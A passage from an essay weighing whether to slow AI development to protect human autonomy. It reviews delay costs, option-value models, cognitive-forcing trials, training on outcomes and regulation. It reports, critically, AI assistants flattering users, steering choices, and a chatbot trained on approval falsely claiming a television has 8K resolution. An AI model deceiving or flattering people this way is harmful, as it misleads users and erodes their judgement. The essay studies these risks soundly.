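A sceptic could reply that nobody has met a perfect adviser. People have learned to distrust those who want to run their lives, usually with good reason, and they may not be able to set this distrust aside for a thought experiment. Their preference for the second life would then reflect how useful autonomy is in ordinary conditions. That may explain part of the preference, but it doesn't show that autonomy is valuable only because it is useful, just as having practical reasons to want friends doesn't show this about friendship.

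The intuition is also much stronger for choices in which deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well, and which therefore fail Raz's independence condition. A chess player who follows moves whispered through an earpiece may win every game, but she hasn't played well. Someone who delegates a thousand small purchases may lose less than someone who lets an assistant choose her husband, so the number of decisions people delegate is a poor guide to how much they lose.

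### Could anything make up for the loss?

Krook's claim that no reward could compensate for losing autonomy is much stronger than the claim that autonomy has some value in itself. He supports the stronger claim with the example of the "happy slave". Slave owners in the American South defended slavery by saying the people they enslaved were happy. Krook replies that a captive can never truly be happy, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

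This rebuts the slave owners, but it does not support Krook's claim. If enslaved people were miserable, they had received no reward, so their case cannot show that a reward would have been inadequate. A test would need someone who had lost her autonomy and was happy, and Krook denies that such a person could exist. His comparison with Britney Spears has the same weakness, because she lived under a guardian against her will and told a judge that she wanted her life back. Her case shows how bad it is to lose control of one's life by force, but it is weaker evidence about people who give up that control gladly.

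Taken literally, the claim also conflicts with choices that nearly everyone thinks reasonable. A patient who has a hip replaced under general anaesthetic gives up all her autonomy for three hours. Krook could say that he means only a total and permanent loss, but people sensibly accept small risks of that too. Driving to a concert carries a tiny chance of a brain injury that would leave the driver permanently unable to decide anything. If nothing could compensate for that loss, the drive would never be worth the risk.

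Elsewhere Krook is more moderate, writing that the loss of freedom is so extreme that it "appears to negate the benefits". On this reading, the loss is very large but not infinite, so it has to be weighed against particular benefits. His discussion of driverless cars shows that the result can depend on which freedom is lost. He cites a study in which cars driven by Waymo's system had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than cars driven by humans. He then imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the night is wet. Giving up the steering wheel seems worthwhile for that much safety, but giving up the decision whether to go out is a much greater loss. The owner could also have avoided the danger by waiting an hour for the rain to stop.

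Health economists compare goods as different as these by asking people how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years with a certain illness. Researchers could ask the same sort of question about autonomy. If the accountant thinks 36 years of running her own life would be as good as 40 years under the perfect adviser, then by her own estimate losing her autonomy would take away 10% of the value of her life.

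Such answers would be rough. People are bad at imagining lives very different from their own, and someone who had followed an adviser for ten years might not give up any time to be rid of it, perhaps because the adviser had changed her values. But anyone who says that autonomy justifies delaying a useful technology is already making such an estimate, and stating it as a number makes it easier to examine.

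### The cost of waiting

Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advances from AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would result in about 6 million more deaths.

Some of the harm from slowing development is a loss of autonomy. People who die waiting for the benefits of AI lose all of theirs, and illness and poverty restrict what the living can do. Even someone who valued autonomy above everything else would therefore have to take those deaths into account.

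A simple calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to autonomy for a person to gain from it. Suppose that advanced AI could arrive now or in a year, and that it would give everyone alive at the time a long and healthy life. It might also permanently take away their autonomy, and a year's delay would make this less likely. Let *m* be a person's chance of dying during the year, *v* the share of her remaining life's value that she would lose if she lost her autonomy, and *d* the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of that loss. On average, the delay loses her a share *m* of that value and preserves a share *d* × *v*, so she gains only if *d* is greater than *m*/*v*. This threshold doesn't depend on how long she would live, because both amounts are shares of the same remaining life.

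The table shows how many percentage points a year's delay would have to cut from the risk, for people with different chances of dying that year. The chances are approximate.

| Share of life's value lost with autonomy | Aged 30 (0.1%) | World average (0.7%) | Aged 80 (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7 | 50 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 5 |

Suppose someone with an average chance of dying in a given year thinks that losing her autonomy would make her life a tenth less valuable. A year's delay would have to reduce the risk of that loss by seven percentage points, for example from 30% to 23%, which is a lot to expect from one year. For a 30-year-old with the same values, one point would be enough. The young and the old could therefore disagree about slowing down even if they cared equally about autonomy. The bottom row applies to people who think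 losing autonomy is as bad as dying, which is probably the closest workable version of Krook's view, and even they would need the delay to reduce the risk somewhat.

The calculation probably overstates the harm of delay, because no technology would save everyone at once. If AI would save only one in ten of the people who die during the delay, every figure in the table falls to a tenth. The person who needed a reduction of seven points would now need a reduction of 0.7 points.

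Slowing frontier development by a year may also delay cures by less than a year. The delay will be shorter if promising drugs are already waiting for laboratories or trial patients, or if researchers could find the same drugs with existing AI systems. Slow clinical trials alone do not shorten it, because a drug discovered a year late still reaches patients a year late, even if its trial takes six years. If medicine improves by other means in the meantime, fewer people will die during the delay.

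On the other side, the calculation counts only deaths. If AI comes to drive most economic growth, slowing it will also leave the living poorer than they could have been, and the poorest people have the most to gain from growth. Businesses would still find new uses for existing systems during a slowdown, so growth could continue, but this would only reduce the loss.

Counting future generations could matter more than any of these adjustments. People not yet born cannot die during a delay next year, but they would live with a permanent loss of autonomy. Counting them strengthens the case for waiting greatly if the loss would be permanent, but much less if people could recover their autonomy within a generation.

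If the danger of losing control of AI already warrants a two-year slowdown, as Amodei's argument might suggest, then any autonomy that people keep as a result requires no further delay. The benefits to autonomy would need to justify only a third year, so the figures in the table would apply only to that year.

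## Whether faster development makes the loss worse

A year's delay can lower the risk to autonomy only if something useful happens during that year. If people would lose the same capacities whether advanced AI arrived in 2030 or 2031, slowing development would only postpone the loss. Postponement has some value, since people would run their own lives for another year. But the third premise is the stronger claim that speed itself makes the loss larger or harder to reverse.

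Faster development could make the loss of autonomy worse in three ways: people and institutions may not have time to adapt, evidence of harm may come too late to act on, and people may commit themselves to uses of AI that they cannot undo. These claims are separate. A teacher may need time to redesign her homework even if the evidence of harm is already clear, and a loss can be permanent even if everyone expected it.

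### Time to adapt

The accountant needs time to learn where her assistant goes wrong. Suppose that after six months she knows it misreads notice periods but handles pension statements well. If the developer replaces the model every four months, what she knows will always be about a version she no longer uses. She will trust the new one too much on some subjects and too little on others. Less frequent releases would help her, and a company could make that change without slowing the training of its next model.

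Some researchers think people will have plenty of time to adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Electricity's gains did not show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study in which 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they conclude that people should worry less about how fast developers improve their models and more about how people use them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies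 that advanced AI will be slow to spread.

For autonomy, the electricity comparison fits organisations better than individuals, because individuals can start delegating to AI without the rebuilding that factories needed to use electricity. A pupil needs only a phone to hand over homework. The Chinese pupils whom Strömberg and colleagues followed were spending much less time on homework within six months. Working hours are also a poor measure of what people delegate, because the accountant can spend just ten minutes asking AI whether to leave her job.

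Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. People who got the internet in the 1990s usually tried it at work or at a friend's house first, waited for prices to fall, and then learned to use it while it was still slow and had little on it. AI companies now release new capabilities to everyone at once, so people have lost that time to adjust and must keep deciding whether to use each new one.

Slow institutions can also make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology. An institution that takes decades to adopt AI may take just as long to protect people from it. For example, a school might need ten years to change how it teaches, even though its pupils changed how they do homework in one evening.

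But existing models have already created this problem. The pupils with the largest measured losses had started using AI by mid-2023. If developers stopped training new models today, schools could adapt to a fixed set of models, but pupils could still use them. Slower frontier development would do more to prevent losses that current models cannot cause. For example, a firm that still needs trainee accountants will keep hiring them until a later model can do their work. The speed of development therefore matters least for schoolwork, where the evidence of a loss is strongest. It matters most for people's place in institutions, although the evidence of a loss there is the weakest.

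It is less clear whether faster development would make manipulation worse. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, faster progress adds little to this danger. The experiment in which AI outperformed professional fundraisers gives some reason to doubt their prediction, though giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests.

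### Evidence that arrives late

Suppose researchers begin a two-year study of how an AI assistant affects its users' judgement. One measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every seven months, the rate in the research Krook cites, an assistant that can complete one-hour tasks at the start of the study will have successors that can complete tasks of about 11 hours by the end. If it doubles every four months, the successors will be able to complete 64-hour tasks.

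Slowing development would narrow this gap but not close it. If the length doubled every 12 months, it would still quadruple during the two-year study. Only a pause lasting the whole study would let researchers publish results about models as capable as the newest ones.

Task length is only a rough guide to effects on autonomy. A model that can program for a week may flatter people no more than one that can program for an hour. A model's effects depend heavily on whether it gives answers or hints, how much people trust it and what they use it for. But task length does limit what people can delegate. An assistant that can do an hour's work might write the accountant's application letter, while one that can do 64 hours' work might run her whole job search. Researchers who studied the first assistant would learn little about how she would fare with the second.

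Some findings stay useful for longer. In the Turkish experiment, a tool that gave hints did far less harm than one that gave answers. This result probably depends more on how pupils learn than on which model they used, so a teacher could still act on it after several newer models have come out.

Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. For example, some rules base a model's safety requirements on the computing power used to train it, so they may miss improvements that come from using more computing power after training.

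Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act before they have good evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. For example, a government that banned AI from all schools and universities in 2023 might have spared its pupils the losses seen in China. It would also have prevented its lecturers from building AI tools like those that raised exam scores in the trial by Li and colleagues.

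A slowdown would ease the dilemma by letting more evidence accumulate before each new step in capability. But slowing down also has serious drawbacks, and governments would have to decide on it with limited evidence. It would also help only if researchers used the time. If nobody began a long study during a two-year slowdown, policymakers would know little more at the end than they did at the start.

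### The value of waiting

When people can't undo a decision, they have a reason to learn more before making it. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose an education ministry is deciding whether to give every pupil an AI tutor. There is an 80% chance that the tutor helps, for a gain of 10 points a year, and a 20% chance that it damages pupils' judgement, for a loss of 30 points a year. The average gain is 2 points a year, or 20 over ten years. After one year of use, in all schools or only some, the ministry would find out whether the tutor helps pupils or damages their judgement.

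| Policy | Points over ten years if schools can drop the tutor | Points if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | 74 | 20 |
| Wait a year while other countries find out | 72 | 72 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 66 | 18 |
| Try it in a tenth of schools first | 72.2 | 66.8 |

If schools can drop the tutor later, the ministry should adopt it everywhere now, because doing so risks only one bad year. If schools can't drop it, waiting for evidence from other countries is worth 52 points more than adopting now. If no evidence arrives, waiting only wastes a year.

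Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The more capable it is by then, the more damage it does, and some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. They suggest that secondary schools might be such a sector, since it may be impossible to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. If a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth, a sector should switch only when

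αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is what the sector gains by switching now. Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected cost of getting stuck. μ is the probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket adds up a stuck sector's future losses, which are the output it would have had from the old technology plus the amount by which the new one's damage, set by δ, exceeds its output. The growth rates of the two technologies are g_O and g_N, and ρ is the discount rate for future gains and losses.

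If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and so would the right side. Each sector should then switch as soon as the new technology produces more. The case for waiting therefore depends entirely on some sectors being unable to switch back.

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so more sectors should switch as time passes. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the probability of a disaster starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 years without one. If a disaster happened, half the sectors that had switched would be stuck with the new technology. The best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption is slower with faster growth because a disaster would do more damage, and the loss from a short delay would be small compared with the gains to come. They stress that the values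 of these quantities are hugely uncertain.

Firms in the model adopt AI too quickly when left to themselves, because they bear only part of the harm. For example, a firm that stops training accountants saves the trainees' wages, but the whole profession has fewer experts later.

This is an argument for slower adoption. The model does not cover slower research, because the new technology in it improves at a fixed rate whatever anyone decides. A school could cite the model as a reason to wait before using AI, but a government could not cite it as a reason to stop developers from training AI systems unless it also showed that nobody can hold back adoption once a system exists. The conclusion about growth also depends on the damage being large. If a disaster would do less damage than the technology is worth, faster growth favours faster adoption.

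Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many people use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines the case where people discover harms only through use. If they can reverse adoption, they should adopt faster, because they will discover any harm sooner and can then stop. In some cases this holds even when they expect the harm to outweigh the benefit. If they cannot reverse adoption, those who expect a net benefit should hold back somewhat, while those who expect a moderate net harm may have reason to adopt a little to learn how harmful the technology is.

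Effects on autonomy fit this assumption fairly well. Gans points out that laboratory tests can find the direct effects of AI but miss what happens once everyone has adjusted to it. In education, for example, AI may demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but over time it may also give them new ways to learn. In the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, he recommends small-scale experiments, and cites social media as a technology now too widespread for any simple regulatory fix. The ministry's figures support his recommendation, since trying the tutor in a tenth of schools preserves most of the value of waiting, even if those schools can never drop it.

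But his argument is not a reason to speed up frontier development. People learn about harms by using existing models, and they could keep doing so while developers paused. A pause would only delay learning about harms specific to models nobody has built yet.

Both analyses assume that people recognise the harm when they see it, but a gradual loss of judgement is easier to miss than a disaster. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously damaging people's judgement. If such damage had a 90% chance of being detected within ten years, ten years without detecting any would reduce the 20% to about 2%. If the chance of detection were only 20%, the estimate would fall only to about 17%. Waiting is therefore worth much less for autonomy than for more visible dangers, unless researchers are looking for the loss.

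### Which losses people can undo

A lapsed skill is usually the easiest loss to reverse, because people generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The accountant's firm may also employ someone who never stopped reading contracts closely. The main obstacle is that the accountant may no longer want to make the effort.

People who never acquired the skill are worse off. A pupil who has a chatbot do his homework for seven years leaves school at 18 with a living to earn and no teacher to help him catch up. Adults do learn algebra and careful reading late, so the loss is not strictly permanent, but each has to catch up individually, at an age when studying is harder. For these pupils, the timing of evidence matters a great deal. If researchers take two years to establish the harm and lawmakers take three to respond, a child who was 11 at the start is 16 by then.

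Institutions can lose a skill altogether. Suppose a country has 1,000 accountants who can check an AI system's work without help. Their careers last 40 years, their retirements are evenly spread, and a trainee needs ten years beside an expert to reach the same standard. If firms stop taking trainees, 500 experts remain after 20 years and 250 after 30. If firms resume training then, their first new experts will be ready just as the last old ones retire. If they resume any later, the last experts will retire before any trainee finishes, and firms will have to rebuild the skill from books, from abroad or with the help of AI.

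Faster development would bring forward the year in which firms stop taking trainees, but it would not shorten the 30 years after that. The danger therefore comes as much from nobody noticing the decline as from speed. Recovery would be harder still if people had lost the influence to make firms start training again, as in gradual disempowerment.

The timing of a pause may therefore matter more than its length. In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI agents that write software unsupervised. If a programmer reviews an agent's early choice only after the agent has built everything else on it, changing that choice may mean redoing much of the work. If she steps in too early, she may not know enough to judge. Reichel and colleagues have not yet tested the well-timed pauses they propose.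 By analogy, a short delay just before firms stop taking trainees might preserve more than years of slightly slower research.

### Better models and earlier alarms

More capable models might protect autonomy better than current ones, in which case slowing development would prolong the harm. A better system might provide the reliable signs of failure that Buijsman and colleagues find missing. A better AI tutor might detect that a pupil was copying and ask him to explain his answer.

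But a model that can do these things may not do them. Companies would still have a reason to keep some of the flattery, and users would have even less reason to practise working alone. Faster development helps autonomy only if developers try to support it, and newer models' mixed results in tests of agency give no sign that this happens by default.

People also point out that earlier alarms about writing and calculators proved overstated. The critics were partly right that skills would decline, since people who can write things down memorise less and many adults can no longer do long division. But these losses mattered less than the critics feared, because the new tools did the same work reliably and, unlike an assistant that gives career advice, did not interfere with people's judgement.

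Past technologies also gave people longer to adjust. Writing took many centuries to reach most of the population. According to the study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, about 20% of US adults took up personal computers within three years of the first mass-market product, while 40% took up generative AI within two. They warn that this comparison ignores that early computers were expensive and that many people use AI only a little. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on a forum, argues that even a slow transformation can be fundamentally different from earlier ones.

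Electricity is the most encouraging precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor report that workers had more autonomy and flexibility after owners redesigned their factories around it. The redesign took decades of experiment, so this history supports the claim that people need time to adapt at least as much as it supports optimism. It does not show that research must slow down to give them that time. Many schools adapted to calculators by teaching arithmetic first and setting some exams without them, while manufacturers kept improving the calculators.

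## Whether design and law would protect autonomy better than slowing

The fourth premise, that slowing development would prevent more of the loss than other remedies, would be false if measures like calculator-free exams could protect people's judgement from AI. To compare a remedy with slowing, it helps to ask which loss the remedy addresses, what evidence there is that it works, and whether it needs slower frontier development.

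### Making people decide first

An assistant can hold back its answer until the user has done some thinking. Researchers call such designs "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid hasty diagnoses. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. In the ordinary designs, they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

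| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Rated the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy. By a rough calculation from these figures, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. For the complete decision, including the replacement, the fall in over-reliance could have been due to chance.

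Participants found the forcing designs more complex and liked them slightly less, though the difference in liking could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Forcing also seemed to help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, they got the complete decision right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For everyone else the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy effortful thinking less are more prone to cognitive surrender, so forcing may be least effective for the people who most need help.

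Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Those who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered the what-if questions, but no group did significantly better than people who got no prompt. Yet participants found the what-if questions more helpful.

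These trials all concern mistakes that a researcher can identify by comparing them with a correct answer. The accountant's decision about her job has no such answer, and the pressure on her judgement builds up over many conversations. *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulative design in longer conversations with AI.

### Hints, questions and warnings

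Assistants that give hints before answers address a different loss, the failure to learn a skill. The evidence for them is stronger. Hints largely removed the harm in the Turkish experiment, and lecturers' own AI tools raised exam scores across 19 universities, in both cases using existing models.

Adults at work seldom have a teacher to choose the hints. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people short writing tasks and six chatbots deliberately made harder to use. One required a prompt of at least 20 words, one made users draft their own answer before it replied, and one blurred its answer unless they held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard. Another replied only with questions. All six increased the work, the time taken and people's sense that the text was their own, though that sense is weak evidence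 of autonomy. Not all of them improved people's memory of the text. The extra effort helped when it went into the writing, but managing the chatbot got in the way.

Koralus argues that AI assistants should rely much more on questions, helping people inquire for themselves, as Socrates did, instead of steering them towards options that someone else has judged best. Unlike hints about fractions, this might protect authenticity. But questions can steer people too. An assistant that asks the accountant five questions about her commute and none about the smaller company's finances has influenced her without recommending anything.

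Buijsman and colleagues propose warning users when an assistant is likely to fail. Software can already detect that a case is unlike anything in a model's training data and tell the user to take care. A system that predicts opioid addiction could also flag prescriptions written by vets, so that a doctor would know to ask whether the drugs were for a pet. Buijsman and colleagues concede that evidence for such warnings is still lacking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on reliance, lists a related measure, showing users the AI's uncertainty, as having no effect.

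They prefer to change the AI's role, because people are poor at watching for rare errors. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system read the images independently, and either could send a woman for further tests. This detected cancer better than the usual pair of radiologists. The radiologist never saw the AI's result, so she got as much practice as before. The accountant could do the same by reading a contract herself and then comparing her reading with her assistant's. But unlike the hospital, which saved a second radiologist's time, she would save no time.

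### Training on results instead of approval

Warnings and pauses don't stop a model from flattering its users. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve people's well-being, argues that training for short-term approval can work against users' long-term interests. A developer could instead reward a model according to how well its advice turns out.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this with shopping advice. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot trained on immediate approval may say that one does, because the customer then leaves happy. In their method, a second model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator rates the advice knowing the result. Raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating, because what it tells the customer doesn't affect the simulated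 facts.

Each purchase scored −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 if the product was suitable, with cheaper products scoring higher. Training the chatbot on immediate approval raised customers' satisfaction but lowered this score to below zero, while training it on simulated results raised both. People in an online study were also more satisfied and made better choices with the chatbot trained on simulated results.

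The method worked on two small models, with another model simulating the customer during training. It suits shopping because there is a clear answer to whether a television has 8K resolution. For the accountant, a simulation would have to predict how both the new job and the assistant would change her. If two years of flattery made her content, she might rate it highly even in hindsight. This training could therefore reduce false reassurance, but it would not settle which values the ratings should reflect.

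Developers could apply any of these designs to existing models, so none of them needs slower frontier development.

### Drills, practice and pauses at work

Reliance drills would have helped the office where nobody noticed that a welfare official had lost most of her ability to spot errors. If the office had planted ten errors a month in the AI's output, she would have caught about eight at first and about two later. The office would have had to remove the errors she missed before they reached a claimant.

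A drill reveals a decline in skill, but regular practice without AI is more likely to prevent one. Buijsman and colleagues point out that pilots and doctors already have to refresh their skills every year. They consider such practice most important for people who are still learning, and for high-risk tasks where the AI's errors are hard to see. It need not take much time. If the accountant reads every tenth contract unaided, she still keeps about nine-tenths of the time her assistant saves her. It is unknown whether that is enough practice, and Buijsman and colleagues know of no trials showing that such training helps people judge when an AI is failing.

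Reichel and colleagues propose well-timed pauses to protect a person's influence over a piece of work. They distinguish the speed of software development (output per unit of time) from its pace (how that speed varies over time). A team could let an AI agent work at full speed on routine code and pause it only before its most important choices. Programmers who wrote all the code themselves had time to think as they wrote, but an agent can finish before they have thought at all. The proposal is untested and based on 20 sources about slower software development, 12 of them from outside the academic literature. Teams could adopt it at any speed of frontier development, because it only slows their own use of AI at certain moments.

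### What the laws require

The European Union's 2024 AI Act protects authenticity most directly. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. This ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

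A developer that took a fee to steer the accountant towards a failing company might well break this law. It would be harder to show that unplanned flattery was purposeful, or that a slow change in her friendships was significant harm. Compliance is also difficult to check from outside, because a regulator would have to show what she would have chosen without that influence and could not learn this from a transcript.

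To address over-reliance, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. But awareness may not be enough, because people in the forcing trials often accepted wrong advice even when the design made them pause. There is also no record of compliance yet, because EU lawmakers have postponed the duties until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Article 14 would cover the screening software that picked up a false entry in the accountant's record, but mostly not her general assistant.

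China's rules on chatbots that imitate a human personality and form emotional ties with users took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 banned emotional manipulation and services designed to replace people's social lives. It also required companies to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to intervene when a user seemed severely dependent. The final rules have applied for less than three months, too short a time to judge their effect on dependence.

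California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue. Starting in July 2027, companies must send the state annual reports on suicide prevention, but these will not cover dependence in general. The law does not restrict flattery. Telling people that advice comes from an AI may do little, since it did not reduce the advice's influence in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

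None of these laws does much to preserve skills or to regulate how companies train their models. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes changes to the oversight of training. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to act in someone else's interests. The paper recommends independent reviews of how companies train and evaluate assistants, and a documented justification whenever a company puts engagement ahead of what is good for users. Reviewers could then look for the incentive to flatter without having to prove that flattery harmed a particular person.

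### Why companies may not adopt the remedies

An assistant that makes people think, or tells them they are wrong, has to compete with one that does neither, so developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a style of assistant is unlikely to be enough to solve this problem, since most people in their experiment picked the sycophantic AI. They add that users can push an ordinary assistant towards validating them.

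Learners differ in the kind of help they want, though. In *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026), 68% of students preferred direct help, while 62% of educators preferred indirect help such as hints. But the learners in *Towards SocratiCode* (2026), who helped design a programming tutor over four weeks, liked having several attempts and a hint before seeing a full answer. People who want to learn to program have a reason to want hints that people rushing to finish an assignment do not. Voluntary designs will therefore tend to reach people who already want to protect their skills.

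If only one developer stops flattering its users, some will leave for a rival that still flatters them. A law can remove much of this problem by binding every company that sells in a country, so that none loses customers to another by complying. Users may still resent the change, and a few will find unregulated models, but the products most people use will no longer flatter them.

Slower frontier training would not change this incentive directly, because companies could keep refining existing assistants on users' approval. Competition might even make flattery worse. If no company could offer a much more capable model, each would have to attract users in other ways, such as making its assistant more agreeable. But a company with no new model to rush out might also spend more time testing how its current one affects users. Neither outcome is certain, and both depend on what companies do with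 existing models, which a law could address directly.

### What slowing could add

| Loss | Main alternative remedy | Evidence for the remedy | What slower frontier development could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils fail to learn | Hints before answers | Good, from randomised trials | Little, because current models can already do the homework |
| People accept wrong answers | Cognitive forcing | Mixed | Longer to learn each model's weaknesses |
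| Flattery distorts beliefs and values | Training on later results, and laws on manipulation | Early results for training, little for laws | Little, unless developers use the time to change their training |
| Professions stop training beginners | Required practice and trainee posts | Almost none | More years before AI can replace the beginners |

The fourth premise therefore looks false for pupils and weak for flattery. It is more plausible for professions and other institutions, where the alternatives are untested and most of the damage would come from more capable models. A government could require firms to keep taking trainees, but it would need to notice the problem, agree on a rule and enforce it before the last experts retired.

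The AI Act shows how long regulation can take. Its oversight duties will apply no earlier than about 40 months after the Act entered into force in August 2024. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will grow about fiftyfold in that time, compared with about tenfold if it doubled every 12 months. Even with the slower growth, overseers would face very different systems from those lawmakers had in mind, but the gap would be much smaller. Slowing development can therefore complement regulation by giving rules time to take effect, though it would help little if lawmakers responded by postponing them again.

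A company that slows down alone delays the most capable AI by less time than it delays its own work. Suppose the leading developer pauses for a year and its closest rival, four months behind, continues at the same speed. The rival catches up after four months and then moves ahead, so the most capable model arrives four months late rather than 12, and the accountant can switch to the rival's assistant in the meantime. The pause could achieve more if it persuaded the rival to stop too, or less if it encouraged the rival to speed up.

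A country acting alone has the same difficulty, since its citizens and firms can use models trained abroad. It can achieve more by regulating products. The AI Act covers systems sold in the EU wherever their developers trained them, so European pupils and job applicants could benefit even if nobody else passed such a law.

Product laws protect autonomy much less when governments compete with each other, since a state that keeps human commanders cannot regulate its rival's army. Slowing its own research would not help either, so both remedies would need an international agreement. A limit on frontier training might be more practical, because inspectors could look for the large data centres it requires, but would struggle to tell whether a foreign ministry official had made a decision or merely signed what an AI system recommended.

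## Whether slowing AI wrongs those who want it sooner

A limit on frontier training would make some people wait for systems they want now. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which 8% of US adults, or about 20 million people if the figure is accurate, said AI was developing too slowly. The fifth premise is that slowing development would not wrong the people who want it sooner.

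A rule can leave people worse off without wronging them. A speed limit delays a driver who is in a hurry, but she has no complaint if it protects other people on the road. She would have a stronger complaint if its only purpose were to make her more patient. Whether slowing AI wrongs people therefore depends largely on the reason for doing it.

### Protecting people from their own choices

Suppose the accountant wants the most capable assistant she can get. She knows she will lose practice at reading contracts, but she would rather spend the time with her parents. If the government delays the assistant to protect her judgement, it overrides her own judgement that the time is worth the lost practice.

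This looks like paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because one believes it will be good for her. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, gives two liberal arguments against it: permitting it tends to do more harm than good in the long run, and it violates a right of autonomy even when it does good. Both apply here, because officials know less than the accountant does about her work and her parents, and anyone who wants to slow AI to protect autonomy can hardly dismiss her right to choose.

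One standard objection to hard paternalism is the "developmental value of choice", meaning that people learn to choose well by choosing. Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism under certain conditions, answers this objection. In the accountant's case, she may learn what to delegate only by trying it. The objection is weaker if she delegates so much that she gets no practice at choosing.

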